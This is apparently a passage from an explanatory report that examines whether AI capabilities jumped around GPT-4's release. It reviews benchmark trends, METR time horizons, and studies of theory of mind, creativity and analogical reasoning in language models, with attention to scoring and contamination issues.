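| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 125–134 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 152–158 |

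GPT-4 came a year after GPT-3.5 and scored 7.2 points higher. Epoch's average gain before progress sped up in 2024 was about 8 points a year, so GPT-4 was roughly on trend. But people who first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT saw GPT-4 only fifteen weeks later, so to them the same gain would have looked like more than three times the usual pace.

The early scores are uncertain because few of the older models took the same tests, and Epoch warns against relying on exact values from before 2023. GPT-3.5 also has only one entry, dated March 2022, although its versions differed. If some of its scores come from later versions, the March 2022 model's true score was below 118.6, and more of the progress happened in the following year.

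The year after GPT-4 stands out more clearly. The record rose by less than a point until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no later model has held first place for nearly as long, and that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors, so even progress at the usual pace could look like a leap to people comparing products.

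METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses a different measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded which of them each model could complete. The shortest, such as picking out a particular kind of file from four names, takes a person seconds. The longest take many hours. For each model they fitted this formula:

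probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. The model's time horizon is therefore *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

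In Epoch's copy of the results, the horizon is about 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and a little over 5 minutes for GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 again dates from March 2022, the horizon grew fourfold in almost two years and then ninefold in one year, so early 2023 does stand out on this measure. But GPT-3.5 was behind the longer trend, and GPT-4 caught up with it. The horizon doubled about every 200 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4, close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI also found that the increases from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (36-fold) and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (25-fold) both fit the longer trend.

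Even the ninefold step may be partly due to the test. Kwa and colleagues used one collection of tasks lasting up to 30 seconds and another starting at one minute, and success rates jump at the boundary between them. That boundary lies between GPT-3.5's horizon and GPT-4's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, also finds a kink in the relationship between task length and difficulty from 2 to 30 minutes, a range that includes GPT-4's horizon.

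The older models are a further problem. OpenAI withdrew most of them in January 2024, so Kwa and colleagues tested replacements that the company advertised as equivalent and plotted them at the original release dates. The replacement for GPT-3 has a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, according to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, so it cannot be the model from 2020. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and lowered the estimate of GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, but METR did not retest GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a sixfold step up to GPT-4 is about as plausible as a ninefold one.

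Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024 because it defines acceleration as a change in the pace of improvement. Its researchers fitted two straight lines to the record scores, required the lines to meet, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That date comes after the slow year that followed GPT-4 and just before a run of much higher scores. Because the lines must meet, the method cannot represent a one-off jump. The 90% interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, to August 2024, so it only just excludes a change of pace at GPT-4's release.

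A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), did allow for a jump. On three of four measures, the best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the overall record has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. The clearest break in these series came about eighteen months after GPT-4. All three measures that showed faster progress rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they cannot be used to date any change in how well models wrote stories or comforted people.

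## February 2023: the claim that theory of mind had emerged

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels, even when that person is mistaken. Psychologists have long tested it in children with stories about a character who holds a false belief. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Michal Kosinski (2023) gave such stories to nine language models. He reported that the newest did about as well as nine-year-old children, although nobody had deliberately built the ability into it.

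### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

In one of the stories, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. Anyone predicting what Sam believes has to set aside their own knowledge that the bag contains popcorn.

Kosinski had text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model of November 2022, complete three sentences about Sam, and reset it after each one. In the first, Sam opened the bag and looked inside, and the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. The second was about what she believed was in the bag, and the model gave "chocolate" 99%. Because the word "believes" might hint that something was wrong, Kosinski left it out of the third, which was about what Sam, delighted with her find, loved eating. The model gave "chocolate" 82% and "popcorn" 14%.

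He also revealed the story one sentence at a time. The probability of "chocolate" reached about 50% once the label and Sam had both appeared, and rose to about 80% when he revealed that she couldn't see inside. It dropped to almost zero when she opened the bag.

The other kind of story involves a moved object. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and the model must predict where John will look when he returns. Research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 20 new stories of each kind, so the model could not recall a published one. Every story had a reversed version, with the popcorn and chocolate (or the basket and box) swapped. A task counted as solved only if the model got all six answers right, three for each version.

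### Scores that rose in steps

Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the 40 tasks. Text-davinci-001, which Kosinski dates to 2020, solved about 30%. Text-davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 70%, and text-davinci-003 solved 93%. He later added GPT-4, which solved 95%. Going by these dates, the scores rose in steps over almost three years.

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes models from before 2022 as having "virtually no ability". That is true of the small models, but the model that solved 30% of the tasks did far better than chance, since flipping a coin for each of the six answers would solve fewer than 2%. Discover's report *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023) made the change look even more sudden. It described the ability as absent until the previous year, and its list of results went straight from GPT-1, which solved nothing,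 to text-davinci-002. It left out the model that solved 30%, so readers could not see that the improvement had come in steps.

The dates can also mislead, because text-davinci-001 was a tuned version of GPT-3, not the original 2020 model. The three davinci models differed in training data and tuning, but Kosinski used outside estimates that put them all at about 175 billion parameters. The rise from 30% to 93% is therefore a difference between product releases, not evidence of a threshold in model size. The evidence on size is much weaker, because he tested no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap.

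### The same models under stricter rules

Kosinski revised the study repeatedly, and its title became more cautious. By August the title was *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), and the journal PNAS published the study in 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*.

The main addition was a set of control stories in which the character's belief is true. John watches Mark move the cat, or Mark phones to tell him, or Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket. A model that always answered as if the character were wrong would pass the original story but fail these. Each task now consisted of a false-belief story, three controls and the reversed versions of all four. Each of these eight stories had two sentences to complete, so a model needed sixteen correct answers to solve one task.

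| Model | Original stories | August 2023 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | about 30% | 10% | 0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 93% | 35% | 20% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | – | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 90% | 75% |

Text-davinci-003 had dropped from the level of a nine-year-old to below that of a three-year-old, although the model had not changed. Neither comparison means much because, as Kosinski points out, the children's averages came from studies with more lenient scoring.

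He separates two causes of the fall, starting from a slightly lower figure of 90% for the original stories. Rewriting the stories on reviewers' advice brought text-davinci-003 down to 60%, probably because the old wording gave too much help. The original cat story ended by saying that John "doesn't know what happened in the room", while the new one ends with him wanting to play with the cat. Stricter counting can't explain this drop, since a false-belief story and its reversal now required only four correct answers instead of six.

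Adding the controls then cut the score from 60% to 20%, and here the counting matters a great deal. If a model gets each answer right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then:

probability of solving a task = *p*¹⁶

If errors are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time per answer would get all 16 answers right on about 19% of tasks (0.9¹⁶). At 98% per answer, it would do so on about 72%. These figures are close to the published scores of 20% for the GPT-3.5 models and 75% for GPT-4. The 55-point gap could therefore come from a difference of about eight points per answer. Any score that requires many correct answers at once can magnify a small difference. The improvement would still be real, since the error rate would have fallen from about one in ten to one in fifty.

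Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because one confusing story can lead to several wrong answers. Each task has four pairs of stories, each made up of a story and its reversal. If text-davinci-003's 60% score applied to every pair independently, it would solve 0.6⁴, or 13%, of tasks. It solved 20%, which suggests that its errors did cluster. This rough calculation also means that the controls need not have been any harder for the model than the false-belief stories. Kosinski connects the fall to superficial language patterns that might have helped older models with false-belief stories, but requiring more correct answers would by itself have produced a similar fall.

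### Small changes to the stories

Before Kosinski added these controls, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman tried eight small changes to the popcorn and cat stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Each change should have led to a different answer, but text-davinci-003 kept answering as it had for the original stories. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer when the model was asked what the character believed.

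| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend told Sam it was popcorn, and she believes her | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around | first container | 97% |
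| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | first container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | first container | 99% |

The results were less uniform when the sentence didn't mention belief. With the transparent bag, the model correctly favoured popcorn as the food Sam loved, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite. Ullman traced the mistake to an accidental double space in the story, which had apparently made the model favour chocolate.

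He argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but it evidently hasn't learned to multiply, because a general method would work for both. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) raised a similar suspicion in a stress test of models' social reasoning. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of people around him.

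Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of selected failures can't show how often a model fails. This objection is fair if the goal is to estimate a success rate, but it is a weaker answer to the multiplication argument, which requires only a clear failure on a problem that the supposed general method should handle.

His other reply was that a model might fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, for example because it didn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by altering the transparent-bag story a little at a time. They concluded that models often fail because they miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. According to the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling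 out such implications removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

That defence works for the glass chest and the plastic bag, but it is much less convincing for Mark, who put the cat in the box himself. To predict where he will look for the cat, a model needs only to track who did what.

GPT-4 later did better on a similar story, in which Mark phoned John to tell him that the cat was in the box. Kosinski found that GPT-4 gave "box" a probability of 100%. But this call came at the end of the story, whereas in Ullman's story it came before Mark moved the cat. Ullman had noticed that text-davinci-003's answers depended heavily on what came last, so GPT-4's test may have been easier.

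### The same tests given to people

These studies compared models with averages from older research on children, or with the answers people would presumably give. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave the same questions to models and to 1,907 adults. The main tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, social blunders and "strange stories" about situations such as misdirection. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B each took every test in 15 separate chats.

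All three models, like the adults, answered almost every false-belief question correctly. Kosinski had published a score of only 20% for gpt-3.5-turbo, but he required sixteen correct answers in a row, while Strachan and colleagues averaged over separate answers and used fewer kinds of control story. Whether GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests in 2023 therefore depended largely on how researchers wrote and scored them.

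The other tests didn't show a general leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher than the adults on irony, hints and strange stories, but GPT-3.5 already matched them on hints and strange stories, though it was well behind on irony. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new versions of every published test in case the models had memorised the answers. GPT-4 did not score significantly lower on the new versions, and GPT-3.5 did worse only on social blunders, where its score on the original questions was already very low.

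The oddest results came from stories about social blunders. In one, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has put them up. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark was hurtful, but usually replied that the story didn't give enough information to tell what Lisa knew. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, did better than the adults on these stories.

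Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 got every story right, which suggests that it could make the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it. When they wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, GPT-4 changed its answers accordingly, as did people. LLaMA2-70B's answers showed no clear difference between these versions and neutral ones, so its excellent score probably came from a tendency to answer that people didn't know.

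Strachan and colleagues also tested alterations like Ullman's. The GPT models again did poorly, but the 757 adults who took this part also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that such changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Unless the adults who failed lack one, failing some of the alterations can't prove that a model does. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models had made their mistakes for the same reason. According to IEEE Spectrum, they were careful not to claim that the models have theory of mind.

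### Which objections still hold

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the evidence as mixed and finds that more tests have not brought researchers closer to agreement. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that stronger commercial models have steadily improved, reaching or sometimes passing the human average on standard tests. It remains unclear whether those scores carry over to unfamiliar situations.

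Much of the newer literature still concerns older models. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested models on chains such as "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 reached adult level overall and beat adults on chains with six levels. But GPT-4 was almost three years old when the paper came out, so its results can't show how the reasoning models of 2026 would handle Ullman's stories.

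The objection that models merely memorised old tests is weaker than it was, because copying can't easily account for GPT-4's results on the stories that Kosinski and Strachan's team wrote themselves. But a model could have learned the general pattern of such stories, and new names and objects don't rule that out. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) still attributes most passes on traditional tests to the presence of those tests in the training data, and cites lower scores on adapted versions. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that even models able to pass a harder test, about what one person thinks another believes, sometimes fail when researchers reword it.

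Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, argue that the sudden improvement in newer models makes it likely that developers trained or engineered them to solve these tasks. The sixteen-answer calculation weakens that argument, because a modest gain per answer could produce the sudden improvement. The calculation doesn't rule out special training, though, and OpenAI has kept GPT-4's training data secret.

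Kosinski and Ullman also disagreed about what passing the tests shows, which higher scores can't resolve. Kosinski argued that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejected that choice, arguing that a test can work well for children and still mislead when a machine passes it in a different way, just as "have a nice day" means less from a recorded message than from a person. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in a research review, *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, that the models' performance resembles that of people but the processes behind it are essentially different.

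Pang and colleagues propose two experiments that could narrow the dispute. One would use tasks built on radically different patterns from those in the published literature. The other would give older models extra training to see whether their scores rise sharply. A sharp rise would mean that training data could explain the later models' improvement without any new ability.

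## From 2023: tests of original ideas and creative writing

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is new and useful. Long before chatbots, they had tests for one part of creativity, divergent thinking, which is the ability to think of many different ideas in response to an open question. The tests are short and written, so researchers could easily give them to chatbots. In 2023 several teams reported that GPT-4 did better on them than the average person.

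### Three tests of divergent thinking

In the Alternative Uses Task, test-takers suggest creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a brick. Judges usually rate each answer for originality, often from 1 to 5. Building a house with a brick would get a low rating, and using it as a paperweight would get a higher one. Some researchers also score flexibility, meaning how varied the answers are. A paperweight, a doorstop and a bookend all hold things in place, so they show less flexibility than a paperweight, pavement chalk and a hot-water bottle.

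The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are a commercial set of tasks whose real questions are secret. *The originality of machines* (Guzik, Byrge and Gilde, 2023) gives an example of a similar question: what would happen if all children became giants for one day a week? One possible answer is that sports companies would have to make much bigger footballs. The publisher's scorers count the relevant answers (fluency), the different kinds of answer (flexibility) and the answers that few earlier test-takers gave (originality).

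The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A computer scores the list using word vectors, which are lists of numbers derived from the contexts in which each word appears. "Shoes" and "soccer" have similar vectors, while "rosemary" and "prickle" do not. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, calculate the score like this:

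score = 100 − 100 × (average similarity of all pairs of words)

Ten words make 45 pairs. The similarity of a pair is the cosine of the angle between its two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An average similarity of 0.19 gives a score of 81, about the mean for the 26,585 people in the study.

None of these tests requires anyone to pick the best idea and develop it. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking had an average correlation of only 0.27 with other measures related to creativity. A high score is therefore a weak sign of creative ability, even in people.

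### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) compared 781 answers from GPT-3 with 774 from 42 students in Amsterdam. Two judges rated the answers without knowing which were which. The students' answers were more original and, by a narrow margin, more surprising, while GPT-3's were more useful. Asked for uses for a tin can, one student suggested a rattle, a knife and a reminder of Andy Warhol. GPT-3 suggested a herb garden, a wind chime and a mini Zen garden. Stevenson and colleagues expected GPT-3 to catch up soon. They called the model davinci-002, which in mid-2022 presumably meant text-davinci-002, so their "GPT-3" was probably an early GPT-3.5 model.

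The following March, in *Artificial muses* (2023), Jennifer Haase and Paul Hanel asked 100 people and five chatbots to think of uses for five objects, including a fork and a toothbrush. Six people who weren't told who had written the answers rated them, as did a scoring program. GPT-4 came out just after the main analysis, so Haase and Hanel tested it separately. Only 9.4% of the people were rated more creative than GPT-4.

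Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots were ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and Copy.ai, a writing tool based on GPT-3. Six raters, who did not know that any answers came from a machine, gave the chatbots' answers an average of 2.91 out of 5 and the people's 2.47. Part of the gap came from poor human answers. In 7% of trials, even a person's best idea scored below 2, while the chatbots' best ideas never scored that low.

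Because the three chatbots took the same test, this study gives the best estimate of the difference between versions. GPT-4's ratings were about 0.6 points higher than GPT-3.5's, but each chatbot had only 11 sessions, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1. Ratings for GPT-3.5, Copy.ai and people did not reliably differ. When Koivisto and Grassini instead scored originality by the distance in meaning between the object and the answer, GPT-4's advantage over the other chatbots disappeared. They suspected that human raters had noticed something surprising in its answers that word distance did not measure. For the box, GPT-4 suggested a "cat amusement park", which the raters liked better than the "cat playhouse" suggested by GPT-3.5 and one of the people.

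GPT-4's results on the Torrance tests were more striking. Guzik and colleagues copied out eight sets of its answers by hand, mixed them with those of 24 students and sent them all to the publisher for scoring. All eight of GPT-4's sets ranked in the top 1% for fluency and originality compared with 2,718 students in the publisher's records. The 24 students averaged around the 60th percentile. GPT-4 did less well on flexibility and did not reliably beat the students on three of the six activities.

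Guzik and colleagues called this a "dramatic and unexpected shift" from GPT-3's results in 2022. But they used a different test, with different students and scorers, and did not test GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which might also have done very well on the Torrance tests. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could score highly, but it can't show how much GPT-4 improved on older models.

### What could have inflated the scores

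The models may have seen the questions before. When Stevenson and colleagues tried other creativity tests on GPT-3, some of its answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or test manuals. Guzik and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the Torrance tests, whose questions are not public. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have memorised answers to those exact questions, but one of the six activities is an ordinary alternative-uses task, so the model could still have picked up suitable ideas from its training data. Koivisto and Grassini accept that chatbots may be retrieving old ideas, but point out that people may be too.

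Later results add to the suspicion. Haase and colleagues gave 14 models the Divergent Association Task with two sets of instructions, identical except that one mentioned the test by name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than 49% of people when the test wasn't named and 78% when it was. They included the name to see whether models, like people, do better when told they are taking a creativity test. But a model trained on text about the test could also have used the name as a clue to which answers score well.

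Chatbots can also write more and faster than people. In the Torrance study the students had a time limit, while GPT-4 had only a limit on the number of answers. Giving more answers brings more chances to score, but it can't explain why the scorers judged 95% of GPT-4's answers on the "just suppose" activity original, compared with 24% of the students'. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) adjusted for the number of answers and still found GPT-4 more original than 151 people.

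Koivisto and Grassini controlled for quantity and length by telling the chatbots how many ideas to give, usually about three to match what people managed, and limiting each idea to three words. But the people had only 30 seconds per object and might have done better with more time. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, which replicated and extended such comparisons, supports this.

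Automatic scoring also distorts results. Koivisto and Grassini noticed that adding "DIY" to an answer increased its word distance, so "DIY cat bed" scored higher than "cat bed" even though the idea was the same. They removed the term, which the chatbots used much more often than people did. Even after such corrections, word distance correlated at only 0.55 with the human ratings.

Randomness can raise these scores too. A model's temperature setting controls how often it chooses less likely words. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 scored higher on the Divergent Association Task at higher temperatures, and beat 72% of people at the highest setting. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) includes a stricter version of the task, which gives the model a cue and counts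 novelty only at temperatures where the answers still fit the cue.

Sampling a model hundreds of times when each person takes the test once does not unfairly raise the model's average score, but only makes it more precise. The number of samples does matter when researchers compare the best answers, and in Koivisto and Grassini's study it favoured people. A person had the top score in six of eight comparisons (four objects, each scored in two ways). But the best of 256 people had far more chances to be exceptional than the best of 11 sessions with each chatbot, so the title's claim that the best humans still win is weaker than it sounds.

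### Stories judged by writers

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' stories with those of professional authors. Ten creative writers judged 48 stories using 14 yes-or-no tests based on Torrance's categories. The models' stories passed only a third to a tenth as many tests as the professionals' did. The researchers then had language models judge the stories, but none of the models' verdicts correlated positively with the human judges'.

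This is consistent with the Torrance results, because a model can be better than most students at listing uses for a paper clip and much worse than a professional at writing a story. But the gap makes it hard to treat the 2023 test scores as proof of general creative ability.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write haikus, film synopses and very short stories, then measured how far apart in meaning the words within each text were. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all three. Haikus and synopses written by people scored higher still, and there were no human stories to compare. The scores measure range, not quality, and the researchers acknowledge that a writer can express a new idea in closely related words.

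### Good answers that resemble one another

Each of these scores is for a single answer or a single list, so if a chatbot gives a thousand people the same unusual idea, the idea can get a thousand high scores even though it is no longer unusual.

On the Divergent Association Task, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. A later version, GPT-4-turbo, used "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists. A list that contains "microscope" may well deserve its score, but the hundredth such list adds little. Koivisto and Grassini decided against running more sessions partly because the chatbots kept repeating some of their ideas in early trials.

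The repetition depends partly on settings, since raising the temperature reduces it. But most people use a chatbot's default settings, and its patterns can spread into their own work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied stories that people wrote with help from ChatGPT and concluded that generative AI "enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content". Readers may therefore prefer each story written with AI help but still find a collection of them more monotonous than a collection written without it. Haase and colleagues also cite research in which college essays by language models contained fewer new ideas than essays written without them.

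The preprint *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models cannot reproduce or sustain the creativity that comes from differences between people. If so, a model that beats the average person could still be a poor substitute for a group of a hundred people.

### The same tests on later models

On most of these measures, scores rose from the 2022 models to GPT-4, then changed little. The rise was between product releases rather than across model sizes.

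In the largest comparison with people, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used Divergent Association Task scores from 100,000 people. GPT-3.5 scored below the human average and GPT-4 above it, which is the clearest sign of a sudden improvement in early 2023. Even this is uncertain, because another study they cite put both models above the average. GPT-4-turbo scored lower than GPT-4, and later versions did not consistently improve. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also tested a wider range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several scored above the human average, but none reached the average of the more creative half of people.

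Haase and colleagues repeated two tests on 14 models in early 2025. The table covers seven of the models and shows the average percentage of people each one outscored.

| Model | Divergent Association Task, test named | Same task, test not named | Alternative Uses Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 79 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 75 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 49 | 69 |
| Gemini Pro | 78 | 63 | 66 |
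| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 71 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 37 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 27 | 77 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini had the best alternative-uses scores of all 14 models but did worse than the average person at listing unrelated words. This would be very odd if both tests measured one general creative ability. It also means that any trend found could depend on which test is used.

Haase and colleagues concluded that models had not become more creative since 2023 and that GPT-4 had got worse on the word task, but neither conclusion is secure. The decline on the word task comes from comparing GPT-4 in 2023, which beat 83% of people in an earlier study, with GPT-4o in 2025, a different model. On the alternative uses task, the average originality score rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3.67 in 2025. Haase and colleagues treated this as no change because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p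 = 0.059), but the 2023 figure covered only five objects, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

Their most quoted finding is that only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top 10% of human scores. Each "response" was probably the average for a whole list of ideas, because the researchers asked for 100 uses at a time and 1,061 is far too few to be the number of individual ideas. A list could contain several brilliant ideas and still have an ordinary average, so the figure doesn't measure how often models have brilliant ideas.

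Zhuo and colleagues asked about model size instead of release date. They gave the word task to 35 models, from 14 million to an estimated 2.4 trillion parameters, and collected about 700 lists from each. After adjusting for the family each model belonged to, they fitted this curve:

score = 66.8 + 11.37*x* − 2.87*x*²

Here *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, apparently in billions. On this curve, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds 8.5 points, and going from 10 to 100 billion adds fewer than 3. The curve then turns down, but any curve of this form must do so somewhere, so the downturn is weak evidence that the largest models are worse. A curve this smooth would also blur any sudden step. Film plot summaries showed diminishing returns as well. The models tested include recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic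 models are outside estimates. Leaving those models out did not change the result.

Larger models do better in studies that also score quality. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that larger models met the demands of a creative task better but did not explore a wider range of ideas. In *CreativityPrism* (2025), larger open models scored higher on a combination of quality, novelty and diversity. The two results are compatible if much of the improvement in the combined score came from quality. That would also help explain why new models can seem more creative to users while scores on the word task barely move.

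The wording of a prompt can affect originality more than the choice of model. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's average originality ranged from 3.48 to 4.26 across ten versions of the prompt, and was highest when the prompt gave the model a persona. That range is wider than the gap between the overall averages of Gemini 3 Pro (4.06) and the much weaker Gemma 3 27B (3.42). A company could therefore make a new chatbot look more original just by changing its hidden instructions.

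## From 2023: tests of analogy and unfamiliar problems

Analogy problems are stricter than divergent-thinking tests, on which someone can score well with ideas that would never work, because most people agree on the answer. Solving one requires noticing that a new situation has the same structure as a familiar one, which psychologists consider central to solving unfamiliar problems. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most such problems. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2023, started a dispute over whether the model could reason or had only seen similar problems before.

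### Letter strings and number grids

In a letter-string problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. The last letter has moved one place along the alphabet, so the expected answer is i j k m. In harder problems, the letters may come in pairs, as in i i j j k k l l, and the solver must change the whole last pair. Harder problems may also use words instead of letters, so that if a b c becomes a b d, "cold cool warm" becomes "cold cool hot".

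Webb and colleagues gave these problems to 57 students and to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that they called GPT-3. The model's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', so if the students had solved half the problems, the model would have solved about 64%. Its lead came mainly from the simplest problems, and its score fell when the researchers left out the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern".

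They also invented a number version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses shapes. One grid has the rows 3 5 7, 1 3 5 and 5 7 ?, and the missing number is 9. Because the format was new, the model could not have memorised the answers. It beat the average of 40 students, although the best student got everything right. Students did clearly better than the model at judging which of two stories had the same pattern of causes and effects as a third.

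Webb and colleagues called the ability emergent because nobody had trained the model for it directly. They did not test a series of model sizes, so the study can't show that the ability jumped as models grew. They compared four OpenAI models with different training. Code-davinci-002, which had trained on computer code, did well on letter and number problems but little better than chance on word analogies such as "love is to hate as rich is to poor". The original GPT-3 was fairly good at the word analogies. This pattern looks more like several skills that depend on the training data than one general ability that arrived all at once.

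de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a replication with the same main title, confirmed the number-grid effects with Mixtral-8x7B. Anyone can download this model, and it has roughly a quarter as many parameters as GPT-3, so the result probably does not depend on GPT-3's size.

### The shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that websites discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar examples. They made the problems less familiar by shuffling the alphabet and moving letters two places instead of one. Their alphabet began x y l k w b and included the sequence t n j r q a. If x y l k changes to x y l b, then t n j r changes to t n j a, because a comes two places after r.

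The 121 students who tried these problems did about as well on them as on the ordinary ones. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six categories. It still did well at deleting a repeated letter and at sorting letters, the two categories that do not require finding a new letter in the alphabet.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested three OpenAI models on a larger set of variations. In the letter-string problems, the study reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the alphabet with a row of symbols. In the number grids, it put the blank in a random position instead of always at the end, or replaced the digits with symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with results for the ordinary and altered alphabets combined in the letter-string columns.

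| Solver | Letter strings, no twist | Letter strings, three twists | Original number grids | Grids with the blank moved | Grids with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 26.0 | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 16.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
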